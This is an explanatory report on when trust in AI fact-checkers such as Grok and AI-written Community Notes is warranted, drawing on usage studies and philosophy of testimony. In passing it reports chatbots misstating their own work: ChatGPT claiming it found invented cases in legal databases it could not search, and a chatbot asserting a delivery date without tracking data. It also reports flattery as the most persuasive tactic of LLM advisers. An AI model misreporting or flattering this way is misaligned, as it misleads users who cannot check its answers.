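# When trust in AI fact-checkers and content verifiers is warranted

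## What are AI verifiers, and what does it mean to defer to one?

An AI verifier is an AI system that people use to judge whether a claim is true or whether a piece of content is authentic. Its verdict may be a single word such as "true", "false" or "mixed", a label such as "AI-made", or a paragraph of explanation. Most people who ask for a verdict cannot inspect the system or the evidence behind its answer, which raises the question of when it is reasonable to believe the verdict.

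A reader on the social network X who doubts a post, such as one claiming that her city has shut all its public libraries, can reply "@grok is this true?". Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, then posts an answer underneath. That question was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026 and found a median wait of 59 seconds. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

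### Kinds of verifier

Chatbots such as Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose systems, and checking claims is one of their many uses. People use them this way well beyond the platform X. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of the people surveyed worldwide use chatbots for news each week, and that a third of those users ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is.

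A platform can also attach a verdict to a post without anyone asking. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contextual warnings, which sit beside a post, from interstitial warnings, which cover the post until the user clicks through. With automated labels, unlike with chatbots, readers can't tell whether an unlabeled post passed a check or was never checked.

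In Community Notes, X's crowdsourced correction system, an AI can write the verdict on a post, but people decide whether the public sees it. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Software has also written notes since September 2025, and it wrote 7.4% of them up to March 2026, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026). An automated evaluator first screens these notes for relevance and abuse, and X labels them as AI-written, according to Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes*. People then rate them. In the system that *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes, software automatically rewrites a rejected note using the raters' suggestions, and the cycle repeats until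 the note holds a "helpful" rating or locks after two weeks.

Detectors of AI-made text and images address the narrower question of whether AI produced an item. Many are classifiers, which developers train on large numbers of human-made and machine-made examples. They score how closely a new item resembles each group. Others look for a watermark, a hidden signal that some generators add to their output. Neither kind checks whether the content is true. A chatbot can write an accurate sentence, and a genuine photograph can mislead people if its caption is wrong.

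Signed provenance data is a record of a file's origin and edits that a camera or editing program attaches to the file and signs with a cryptographic key. The best-known standard comes from an industry coalition called C2PA. Checking the signature is a calculation that needs no AI, though a platform may show the result next to an AI verdict. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show whether someone staged the scene. A missing record shows almost nothing, because many devices never add one and many websites remove them.

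### How a claim checker works

Tang and colleagues list four steps that AI-based checkers copy from human fact-checkers: detecting the claim, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. Each step can go wrong in its own way. In a chatbot, one language model may carry out all four.

Suppose the library post reads: "Unbelievable. They shut every library in this city and gave themselves a raise." The post expresses anger and makes two checkable claims. The system has to work out which city it refers to, who "they" are and which claim the reader doubts. If she doubts the library closures and the system checks only the pay rise, its verdict may be correct but won't answer her question.

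The system next searches for evidence by turning the claim into search queries and picking out the passages that look most relevant. A model that skips this step has only its training data, which stops at some date. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written community note that placed an event of September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", as if his second term had not begun. Human raters kept the note off the site. Models that do search can still go wrong, since the results may include the rumor in question. Chatbots can also repeat misinformation when a good source exists. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several chatbots about false claims and fake content both before and after publishing its own articles on them. Models do seem to check claims better when they are given curated evidence. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's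 *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports on a test of 15 language models against more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated.

The system then compares the passages with the claim. Suppose it finds a council notice that every branch will close for repairs until May. The notice may literally confirm the post, but most readers will have taken the post to mean that the closures are permanent. A sensible checker might answer "mixed", though even people find it hard to separate "mixed" from "false". When two human coders sorted 100 of Grok's replies for Wack and Warren, they agreed on 99% of the replies that both had coded as either true or false. Agreement dropped to 84% when "mixed" and "declined" were included.

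Last, the system writes its justification, which is often the only part the reader sees. This text may not reflect what determined the verdict. A language model can write a plausible defense of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one.

### Who asks, and who sees the answer

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines how people used Grok on X in the first months after the site integrated it. The researchers drew a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and used another language model to sort them by purpose. Two research assistants labeled 500 by hand as a check. Users requested general information in 36.6% of exchanges and asked Grok to verify something in 17.8%. Debate (12.5%) and humor (9.9%) were the next most common purposes. Politics came up in 38.0% of exchanges and entertainment in 35.5%. Just under half of the prompts were in English.

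Other counts of verification differ, probably because researchers define it differently. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, classed 21.7% of a later English-language sample as fact-checking, at a time when more than 7 million posts a week called on Grok. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, put verification at 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, or more than 1.5 million English-language requests in about eight months.

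People mostly doubt plain factual claims. In the sample from early 2026, Wack and Warren found that 89.8% of answered requests concerned whether a stated fact was true. About 5% concerned whether an image or video was authentic, and slightly fewer concerned whether someone had really said a quoted line. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the doubted posts to be true. That figure includes Grok's errors, but it suggests that a verifier on X has to confirm claims about as often as it debunks them.

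Few people besides the person who asked see the answers. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample drew 44 impressions and no likes, replies or reposts. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started those conversations had a median of 39,304. A wrong verdict therefore reaches few people directly, but few people are then able to notice the error and point it out to the person who asked.

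For most people who ask Grok to verify a post, its answer is the only check available. Only 4.9% of the posts on which people called Grok ever received a community note, whether or not the note was shown. The median verification request came about six hours after the post, while the first note rated helpful took 21 hours.

Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of users prompted Grok just once. Their data are only a sample, so some of these users must have prompted it more often than the data show. Still, someone who has asked a verifier only one or two questions knows almost nothing first-hand about how often it is right.

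### Reliance, trust and deference

Not everyone who asks "is this true?" wants to know. Wack and Warren coded 24.4% of the requests they studied as rhetorical or as containing no question, and Mei and colleagues found that 18.9% of interactions involved users looking for support in an argument. Someone who tags Grok to embarrass an opponent may not change their mind about anything when it replies. The number of requests is therefore weak evidence of how many people believe the answers, and it helps to have separate words for the different things a person can do with a verdict.

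Reliance is broader than trust or deference. A person relies on a verdict when she lets it affect what she does or thinks. A journalist who reads "false", treats it as a tip and rings the city council is relying on the verifier, though she does not yet believe the verdict. Trust is a standing expectation that the verifier will be right, firm enough that one stops checking. Some philosophers reserve the word for people, who can betray trust, but this report uses it more loosely. Trust usually leads to deference, which means accepting a verdict because the verifier gave it, without settling the question oneself. The reader in the library case defers if she concludes that the closures were made up because Grok called the post false. If she opens the council's notice and reads it, she defers to the council instead. Hardly anyone traces a claim back to the original evidence, so deference is not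 in itself a failing.

Deferring to an AI verifier can go badly, though. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports experiments in which fact-checks from language models significantly changed people's trust in news even when the fact-checks were wrong or inconclusive. This is roughly what we would expect if people were deferring rather than weighing the evidence themselves.

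Trust in a verifier is warranted when the verifier is reliable on the question being checked and the person has good reason to think so. Trust is blind if it would stay the same whether or not the verifier was reliable.

Suppose two users, Amina and Ben, ask the same verifier about the library post. It correctly tells them the post is false, and both believe it. Amina has asked this verifier about local politics for a year, recorded its verdicts and later checked them against what happened. It was nearly always right. Ben uses it because the button is there and its answers are confidently worded. If the verifier were replaced without their knowledge by one that guesses, Amina would find many errors when she checked its verdicts, and would stop using it after a few weeks. Ben would carry on as before. Amina's trust in the original verifier was therefore warranted, while Ben's was blind, although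 no one could have told the difference from the verdict they received.

Ben used a reliable source and it gave him the truth. Reliabilists, philosophers who hold that a reliable process makes a belief justified, may well count his belief as justified, and for this one verdict that is hard to deny. But he would have believed a bad verifier just as readily, and he has no way to find out which sort he is using.

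Trust can also fall between warranted and blind. In 2025, Grok began posting, unprompted, about "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification," according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Suppose a similar change makes the verifier unreliable on local politics the morning Amina asks it a question. Her reasons for trusting it are as good as they were the day before, so her trust is reasonable, but it isn't warranted because the verifier is no longer reliable. Or suppose she asks about a war photograph, when a year of notes on council business is little evidence of how reliable the verifier is on that subject.

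### Why users cannot audit a verdict

Opacity is the user's inability to inspect or follow how a verdict was reached. It covers several different problems, since the user may lack access, expertise or time.

Access is the most familiar problem. The companies behind the large chatbots keep most of how they work private, and an outsider may not learn that a chatbot's instructions have changed until something goes visibly wrong. Community Notes publishes its data, but Purnell points out that X has not documented who operates the AI accounts that write notes, which models they run on or how X decides whom to admit.

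Access to a verifier's code or sources does not help someone who cannot understand them. X, for example, publishes the code that determines which community notes appear. Wack and Warren examined it and found that only notes calling a post misleading can be shown publicly. A note confirming that a doubted post is true can never appear, however helpful raters find it. X's documentation states this policy, but only someone who can read the code can confirm that the software follows it. Expertise in the subject matters too. A reader could have every source behind a verdict on a vaccine trial and still be unable to tell whether they support it.

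People also defer to save time. Among people who use chatbots for news, 39% told the Reuters Institute that they do so because it is faster than the alternatives. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about following links, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and only 4% said they always or often click through to the original source. Anyone with time to audit every verdict would have time to look into the claims directly and would hardly need the verifier, so it would be unfair to blame laziness for how rarely people click through.

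### False alarms, misses and stated confidence

A verifier can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it calls a true claim false or a genuine item fake. A miss is a failure to flag a false claim or a fake. Grok missed a fake in September 2026 when it repeatedly identified an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture. Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence, which is neither kind of error but doesn't help the user determine whether the photograph is real.

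Users who defer to a verifier will believe something false after a miss and doubt something true after a false alarm. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the balance between these two errors. A verifier that called every claim false would never miss, but it would be useless. False alarms can also make people more skeptical of warnings in general, an effect that Tang and colleagues describe in their review of earlier research.

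Stated confidence is how sure the verifier presents itself as being, whether in a number or in words. A number can be tested. If a verifier labels a thousand posts "90% likely to be false", about 900 of them should turn out to be false. In an online experiment with 537 people, Tang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with probabilities and found that participants who saw probabilities formed more nuanced opinions. That nuance is useful only if the probabilities are accurate, which has to be tested separately against known outcomes. Confidence expressed in words is harder to test, because a verifier that is right nine times in ten and one that is right six times in ten can both say "This is definitely fake".

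## Is an AI's verdict testimony or an instrument reading?

Suppose a reader believes the library post is false because Grok called it false. She may be taking Grok's word for it, as she would a neighbor's, or she may be treating Grok like a thermometer, as a device whose output usually matches the facts. Philosophers have separate accounts of when each kind of belief is reasonable, and she must meet different conditions under each.

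### Default trust in what people say

In philosophy, testimony is what we learn from other people's word. *Testimony* (Gelfert 2018) quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Hardly anyone disputes this, but philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe what people say.

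Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they think this evidence can come from other sources of knowledge together with ordinary inference, especially induction (generalizing from past cases). If a neighbor's reports about the council have usually matched what the hearer later saw for herself, she has a reason to believe the next one.

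Anti-reductionists allow default trust, meaning that a hearer may believe a speaker without evidence of reliability unless there is reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, thought that people naturally tend to believe one another and to tell the truth, as Pang (2024) explains in *Is Epistemological Reductionism Defensible?*. Much later, C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody can justify our reliance on testimony without relying on testimony. Hume's generalization that reports usually match the facts has this problem, because no one has personally checked more than a small fraction of the reports they believe. Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, much like perception or memory, according to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*.

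Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993) is the best-known modern form of default trust. Under this principle, a person is entitled to accept "something that is presented as true" if she understands it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She needs no evidence that people generally know what they are talking about, because the entitlement doesn't rest on experience. Burge argues, roughly, that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend toward the truth unless something interferes. This argument is contested even for human speakers. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2018) sets it out and raises three doubts about it.

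The epistemologist Alvin Goldman isn't sure that we need such a principle. In *Experts* (2001), he suggests that even young children may have good evidence for trusting people. A small child mostly hears adults talk about things in plain view, such as a toy under the piano, and can see that the adults are looking at those things. She could reasonably conclude that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know.

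Goldman doesn't press the idea, because evidence about the speaker matters on either view. If you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you probably have some right to believe him. If you then open your eyes and find that he is wearing a blindfold, you lose whatever right you had, wherever it came from.

### Lacking the expert's reasons

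John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. A patient doesn't have her doctor's reasons for prescribing a drug. She may not have seen the trial data, couldn't say how well they support the prescription and doesn't know the objections to it. Hardwig still thought she could gain knowledge from the doctor. But Goldman points out that if her trust is blind, it seems she can't be rationally justified in it, which is a kind of skepticism.

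Goldman grants in reply that the patient lacks the expert's reasons, but says she may have different reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. She might know, for instance, that the doctor's earlier diagnoses proved correct. Track records are one of five kinds of evidence that Goldman discusses. He claims only that a novice can sometimes have such reasons while remaining a novice, not that they are easy to get.

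Amina, who kept a year of notes on her verifier, had R* without R. Her trust was blind in Hardwig's sense, because she couldn't follow how the verifier reached its verdicts, but it wasn't blind in the way Ben's was.

Goldman's reply applies fairly easily to AI, as does reductionism generally, because a machine can have a track record just as a person can. But users have very little of this evidence. The lifetime of experience that helps a reductionist judge people is almost no help in judging language models, and most users in the 2025 sample of Grok exchanges appeared in it only once.

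Default trust is harder to extend to an AI. Reid's version depends on a natural human inclination to tell the truth, and a language model has no human nature. Burge's wording looks more promising because it doesn't mention a speaker, but it does require that something present the claim as true, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can do that. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) argue that we should take seriously the thesis that chatbots make assertions, and also that the recent objections to it are weighty.

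### The argument that AI cannot testify

One argument concerns intentions:

1. To testify, a speaker must intend to communicate something.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. So AI systems cannot testify.

Most theories of testimony lead to this conclusion, according to Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024). Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", though she doesn't deny that a passenger can learn the time of a train from them.

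The first premise is weaker than it looks. Freiman, who accepts the second premise, cites Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death. Readers learn about Plath's life from them, and philosophers have counted such documents as testimony, although she didn't directly intend to tell those readers anything. The second premise is also open to challenge, since a few philosophers credit current systems with something like beliefs or intentions, but the case against AI testimony doesn't depend on that premise.

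Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, build their argument on responsibility instead:

1. To assert a claim is to take responsibility for it.
2. Only a moral agent can take responsibility.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot assert anything, and therefore cannot testify.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting a claim means undertaking to defend it with reasons and to act in line with it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to leave, hasn't grasped what the words commit a speaker to. For the third premise, Sparrow and Flenady argue that we can't make sense of a machine feeling remorse or suffering punishment. They add that any other reason for denying moral agency to machines would serve their argument equally well.

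Critics of the argument will probably challenge the link between assertion and moral responsibility. *AI assertion* defends a different test, on which an entity can assert if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Being open to sanction seems to demand less than being capable of remorse. Even so, a language model that has only been pre-trained fails the test, because its outputs don't have that descriptive function. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, either chatbots don't speak and we are badly mistaken about their output, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility.

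If a user knows that a verifier's "false" verdicts go together with false claims, those verdicts give the user evidence, whether or not the verifier has asserted anything. This holds even if Sparrow and Flenady are right that a machine's output, taken by itself, gives nobody a reason to believe anything, and that a person has to vouch for it first. They discuss Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. They accept that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because squawks and red things go together, even though the parrot asserts nothing. The same reasoning must apply to a verifier's verdicts.

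The reader has no one to answer for a mistake. Community Notes comes closest to providing someone, since human raters approve an AI-written note before the public sees it. When Grok replies in under a minute, the obvious candidates are xAI, which built the system, and any user who repeats the verdict. If the reader tells her neighbors that the libraries are open, she is vouching for that claim. Sparrow and Flenady hold that "the machine said so" may excuse her but doesn't justify what she told them. To vouch properly, she would need some way to assess whether the verifier works, though they allow that this needn't include a full explanation of how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched the machine over time and found it reliable.

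### New concepts, models and hybrids

Freiman reserves the concept of testimony for humans and adds a separate concept, "AI-testimony". An output counts as AI-testimony if it states or implies a proposition, an AI generated it and no other person was directly involved in delivering it, and receiving it feels like receiving testimony from a human. The people and institutions behind the system remain responsible for the truth of the output.

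A Grok verdict fits this definition easily, but the definition doesn't help us decide whether to believe the verdict. That is the main complaint of Bell (2026) in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech. Bell also thinks the definition draws the line in an odd place. If a student generates several essays with a chatbot and hands in the best one, her professor may learn something from it, but the essay might not count as AI-testimony because she chose it.

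Bell would rather keep the old concepts and reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without believing that they are. He adapts a method of argument by analogy from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The first step is to find features that the AI shares with a human source. The second is to check that those features justify relying on the human, and the third is to check that no known difference between the two undermines that justification for the AI. A good track record passes all three steps, because it is a reason to rely on a human expert and nothing about being a machine seems to cancel that reason.

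Bell's main illustration is an argument by Amber Ross, who starts from Hardwig's point that laypeople may defer to an expert even when they can't follow the expert's reasoning. On Hardwig's conditions, they defer legitimately only if they haven't done the reasoning themselves, couldn't do it and couldn't assess the evidence. Bell shows that these conditions must be adapted to AI with care, because changing the first to "no person or transparent system has done this task" would excuse people from checks that take a minute. In the library case, for example, the reader could open the council's notice and understand it. Many of the claims that people send to Grok are plain factual ones, and for these the verifier seems closer to an assistant who looks up what the reader could check herself than to a medical specialist.

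The analogy is weakest on sincerity, the feature that default trust needs most. Bell lists sincerity among the human features that have no AI counterpart, along with vulnerability to the consequences of being wrong. If we trust strangers by default partly because people are mostly sincere, then Hesse's last step fails, and the default doesn't transfer to AI. Bell's method can support trust in a verifier with a good record without supporting trust in one that is new to the user.

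Whether an AI could be an expert, rather than just resemble one, depends on what expertise involves. For Goldman, an expert has a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions with it. Some chatbots might meet this definition if we ignore the word "beliefs". Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that none are experts, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. In their view, a person who has properly made an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it that can be an expert. That may describe a professional fact-checker with a good tool, but it hardly describes someone who tags Grok under a single post.

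Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think that critics of comparing AI to experts have missed the point of the comparison, which was to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust without literally being an expert. They suggest that "scientific instrument" and "expert" may both apply to the same system. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) also finds that neither category is adequate alone, and notes that testimony doesn't cover everything people do with chatbots. This seems right about verifiers. A journalist who treats a verdict of "false" as a tip and calls the council to check is using an instrument, while a reader who simply believes the verdict is much closer to taking someone's word.

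### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

The instrument view has its own problem with opacity, which philosophers of computer simulation have studied for years. A climate or epidemic simulation runs through far more steps than anyone could check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) call a process opaque to a person if she can neither access nor survey all the steps of its justification. Most computational processes are opaque to humans in this sense and will stay so. If justification required checking the steps, scientists would not be justified in believing their simulations.

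Durán and Formanek answer with computational reliabilism, which holds that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take the idea from Goldman's more general theory, process reliabilism, and borrow his example of an espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, a good cup today makes another one tomorrow more likely. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

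They then add a demand that Goldman's theory leaves out. Standard reliabilism asks only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone can show it. Durán and Formanek require researchers to have reasons for thinking that their tests of reliability are themselves any good. They list four sources of such reasons:

- verification, which checks that the program correctly implements the mathematical model, and validation, which compares its results with the world
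- robustness analysis, which looks for results that hold up across quite different models
- the history of which methods have worked and which have failed
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself

Each source needs support in turn, and they admit they can't say where the chain ends. Still, the added requirement brings their view close to warranted trust. Ben had no such reasons, so he would satisfy Goldman's version but not theirs.

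Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* and warns against inferring reliability from an accuracy score. His example is a 2016 system that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán argues that nobody was justified in believing its outputs despite this score, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances and the system analyzed only faces. Similarly, a claim checker that had learned to call angrily worded posts false might do well on a test set in which most of the angry posts happened to be false, but its verdict on the library post would still be worthless.

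A system can also be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Durán writes that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment. Similarly, a verifier could have a good record on claims about American national politics and a poor one on claims about a Danish town council.

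### A thermometer, a stranger and a chatbot

A kitchen thermometer is an easy case for the instrument view. Few people could explain how a digital one works, but anyone can put it in ice water and see whether it reads 0°C. It measures a single quantity, so a couple of checks are decent evidence about the readings in between. Theories of testimony have little to add, though they still apply when owners skip the test, as most do, and rely on people at the manufacturer to vouch for the device.

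When a traveler asks a stranger for directions to the station, an anti-reductionist requires only that the traveler stay alert for reasons to doubt him, such as a suitcase and a map that suggest he is a visitor too. A reductionist wants evidence, but the traveler has plenty of a general kind, having asked for directions before and usually arrived. The instrument view fits this case poorly, because nobody has ever tested this particular man's reliability. But he can say that he doesn't know the way, and he would probably be embarrassed to give wrong directions, and both are reasons to trust him.

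A chatbot lacks most of what helps us decide whether to trust a stranger or a thermometer. It will take almost any question, as a stranger will, so a correct answer about the capital of France is little evidence that it is right about last night's council meeting. It also feels no more embarrassment than a thermometer does. The reductionist therefore asks the user for evidence about this verifier on this sort of claim. Computational reliabilism requires much the same, plus some reason to think the tests behind that evidence were sound. Sparrow and Flenady ask the user to find a person who can competently vouch for the verifier.

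In practice, treating a verdict as an instrument reading usually still means relying on testimony. Durán and Formanek wrote about researchers, who can run validation tests or at least read them. Someone scrolling through X can't do either, so she depends on the testers' word that a verifier did well and has to decide whether to trust them.

### When a fluent answer costs nothing

Of these views, only anti-reductionism would let her skip all this and accept an answer because it is clear and intelligible. That policy makes some sense with human speakers, because making up a detailed false story takes some effort and a speaker who gets caught faces consequences. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, adds that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, an attitude he regards as a form of respect. He argues that language models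 are not cooperative speakers.

A language model can produce a false paragraph as easily as a true one. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that tells a customer, "Your package arrives Tuesday", when it has no access to tracking data. The sentence would read the same if the system had looked the package up. Goldman already doubted smoothness as a sign of expertise in humans, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can fake it, and in chatbots it is close to useless as a sign.

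A source can be reliable even if its verdicts take little effort to produce. A thermometer reading takes none, and developers can train a model to be accurate even if it doesn't care about anyone. But then the verdict is worth believing because of the training, and a user can't tell from the prose whether the training succeeded. She would need evidence about its results, which is the kind of evidence reductionists already required.

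Burge's principle lets stronger reasons override default trust, so a defender might answer that knowing chatbots sometimes produce confident falsehoods is such a reason. But people sometimes say false things too, and Burge doesn't think this general fact cancels our trust in one another. A better explanation of the difference, I suggest, is that default trust in people works tolerably well because hearers can often notice when to withdraw it. People hesitate, or have an obvious motive to mislead, or plainly can't see what they are describing. A chatbot that has retrieved no evidence may describe the traffic as fluently as one that has. Magnus reaches a related conclusion in *On trusting chatbots*, which surveys how we judge more familiar sources and finds that chatbots present a new challenge.

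## How can someone who cannot check the answer choose a good verifier?

Suppose the reader is worried about another post, which claims that the weedkiller her city sprays in its parks gives children asthma. She asks two chatbots. Chatbot A calls the post true, Chatbot B calls it false, and each cites medical studies she isn't trained to evaluate. She could have checked the library post herself by opening the council's notice, but no similar document will settle this claim for her.

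Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A novice, in his sense, has no opinions on the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them in choosing between two experts who disagree. She also can't become an expert before she has to decide. She needs evidence about the sources, because default trust doesn't help her choose between them. Burge's principle would entitle her to accept either answer by itself, but the two answers contradict each other.

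Goldman compares someone who cannot check the answer to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. A user can do a little of this with chatbots. If chatbot B answered without searching, and its training data stop before the city changed weedkillers, then it had no information about what the city sprays now.

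Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A later section considers whether verifiers that agree may be making the same mistakes.

### The arguments each side gives

An argument can directly or indirectly justify a novice in believing its conclusion. It does so directly when she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This rarely happens, because most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice can't tell whether they are true. Even if she accepted A's account of a study, she couldn't tell whether the study shows that the weedkiller causes asthma.

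A novice can get indirect justification from how a debate between experts goes. Suppose one expert answers every objection, while the other never answers the first's. The novice can't judge the answers, but she can see which expert gives them. Goldman suggests she may reasonably infer that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

She could stage such a debate by pasting A's answer into B and B's into A. But a language model can produce a rebuttal to almost anything, so neither chatbot is likely to run out of rebuttals. Thomas Grundmann doubts that this kind of evidence helps much even with human experts. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, he argues that a quack can offer as many rebuttals as an expert, and that a novice would already have to know the subject to count only the good ones.

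Fluency is close to useless as a sign of expertise in chatbots. Magnus explains that it works better in people because those who learn to talk like physicists usually pick up some physics too. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanor is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it, as there is for expert witnesses. There is also a market for pleasant chatbots, and companies use human feedback to adjust the chatbots' tone.

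*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell a good case from a bad one in conversation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In most of the experiments the adviser was a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to defend. Models defending the correct answer were more persuasive than models defending the wrong one only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants.

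Some parts of an argument are exoteric, meaning that a novice can check them. If A cites a study, she can check whether it exists and whether it contains the sentence that A quotes. Magnus recounts that a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it claimed to have found them in legal databases, although it couldn't search any. A quick search would have shown that the cases didn't exist. Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a real study may not support the verdict.

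### Appraisals and credentials

Goldman also says a novice can rely on meta-experts, people who can judge who the experts are. He counts degrees and professional accreditation as judgments of this kind, since institutions award them to people who have mastered a field's methods. For chatbots, the nearest equivalents are accuracy tests, which the next section covers, and outside audits.

Goldman also thinks that a novice who has verified that someone is an expert can reasonably expect the people that expert trained to be competent. The success of a company's last model is weaker evidence that its new one will do well, because a company can release a new model under an old name before any outsider has tested it, whereas universities examine each student before awarding a degree.

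Appraisals can also conflict. If chatbot A's maker publishes a test on which A scores higher, and chatbot B's maker publishes one on which B scores higher, the novice has the same problem as before, except that she must now choose between two appraisers instead of two chatbots.

### Who owns, instructs and profits from the verifier

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a novice with no other evidence should believe the other. Interests can also distort sincere opinions. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies.

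A chatbot has no career or investments to protect, but the owner who controls its training and standing instructions does. A user therefore has reason to be cautious when she asks Grok about Elon Musk, X or a rival AI company. Musk's ownership gives her little reason to doubt what Grok says about the weedkiller and asthma. It would be more useful to know whether the weedkiller's manufacturer pays either chatbot's owner for advertising.

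Instructions deserve separate attention because they can change quickly. A chatbot's owner can alter the answers everyone gets that day by rewriting one set of instructions, while a drug company that wants more favorable research has to find and fund researchers.

Goldman worries about biases that affect an entire field, because a novice can't detect them by comparing its members. A and B may both have such a bias, because every company that sells a chatbot gains when users come back and so has some reason to make its answers agreeable and confident.

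Each side can also easily accuse the other of bias. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that climate contrarians accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and that scientists do depend on grants and prestige. He doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but he doubts that an outsider who is really unsure could tell which is more compromised. Unlike Levy's novice, a chatbot user can ask each chatbot about several well-established claims that embarrass its owner and see whether it admits they are true.

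### Track records and the eclipse

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but he sees a puzzle in using them. To score an expert's past answers, the novice has to know the right ones, which by definition she doesn't.

His solution is that whether a statement is esoteric depends on who is considering it and when. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether this was true, but on the day, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell. The statement will then be exoteric, and a novice with a record of an astronomer's prediction will be able to check whether it was right. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know what will fix it, but she can feel whether the room is cooler after the technician leaves.

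A run of successes is impressive partly because guessing would rarely produce it. Goldman mentions doctors, who choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. A verdict of "true" or "false" is much easier to guess correctly. Someone who flips a coin for each verdict will get at least eight out of ten right about once in every 18 attempts, so a high score on a few verdicts is weak evidence that a verifier is good.

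Grundmann thinks that track records help laypeople only in some fields, because experts in others, such as history and mathematics, seldom make predictions that a layperson could check. People who use verifiers can make better use of track records, because most of what they ask about is plain fact, and some of it becomes public knowledge within weeks.

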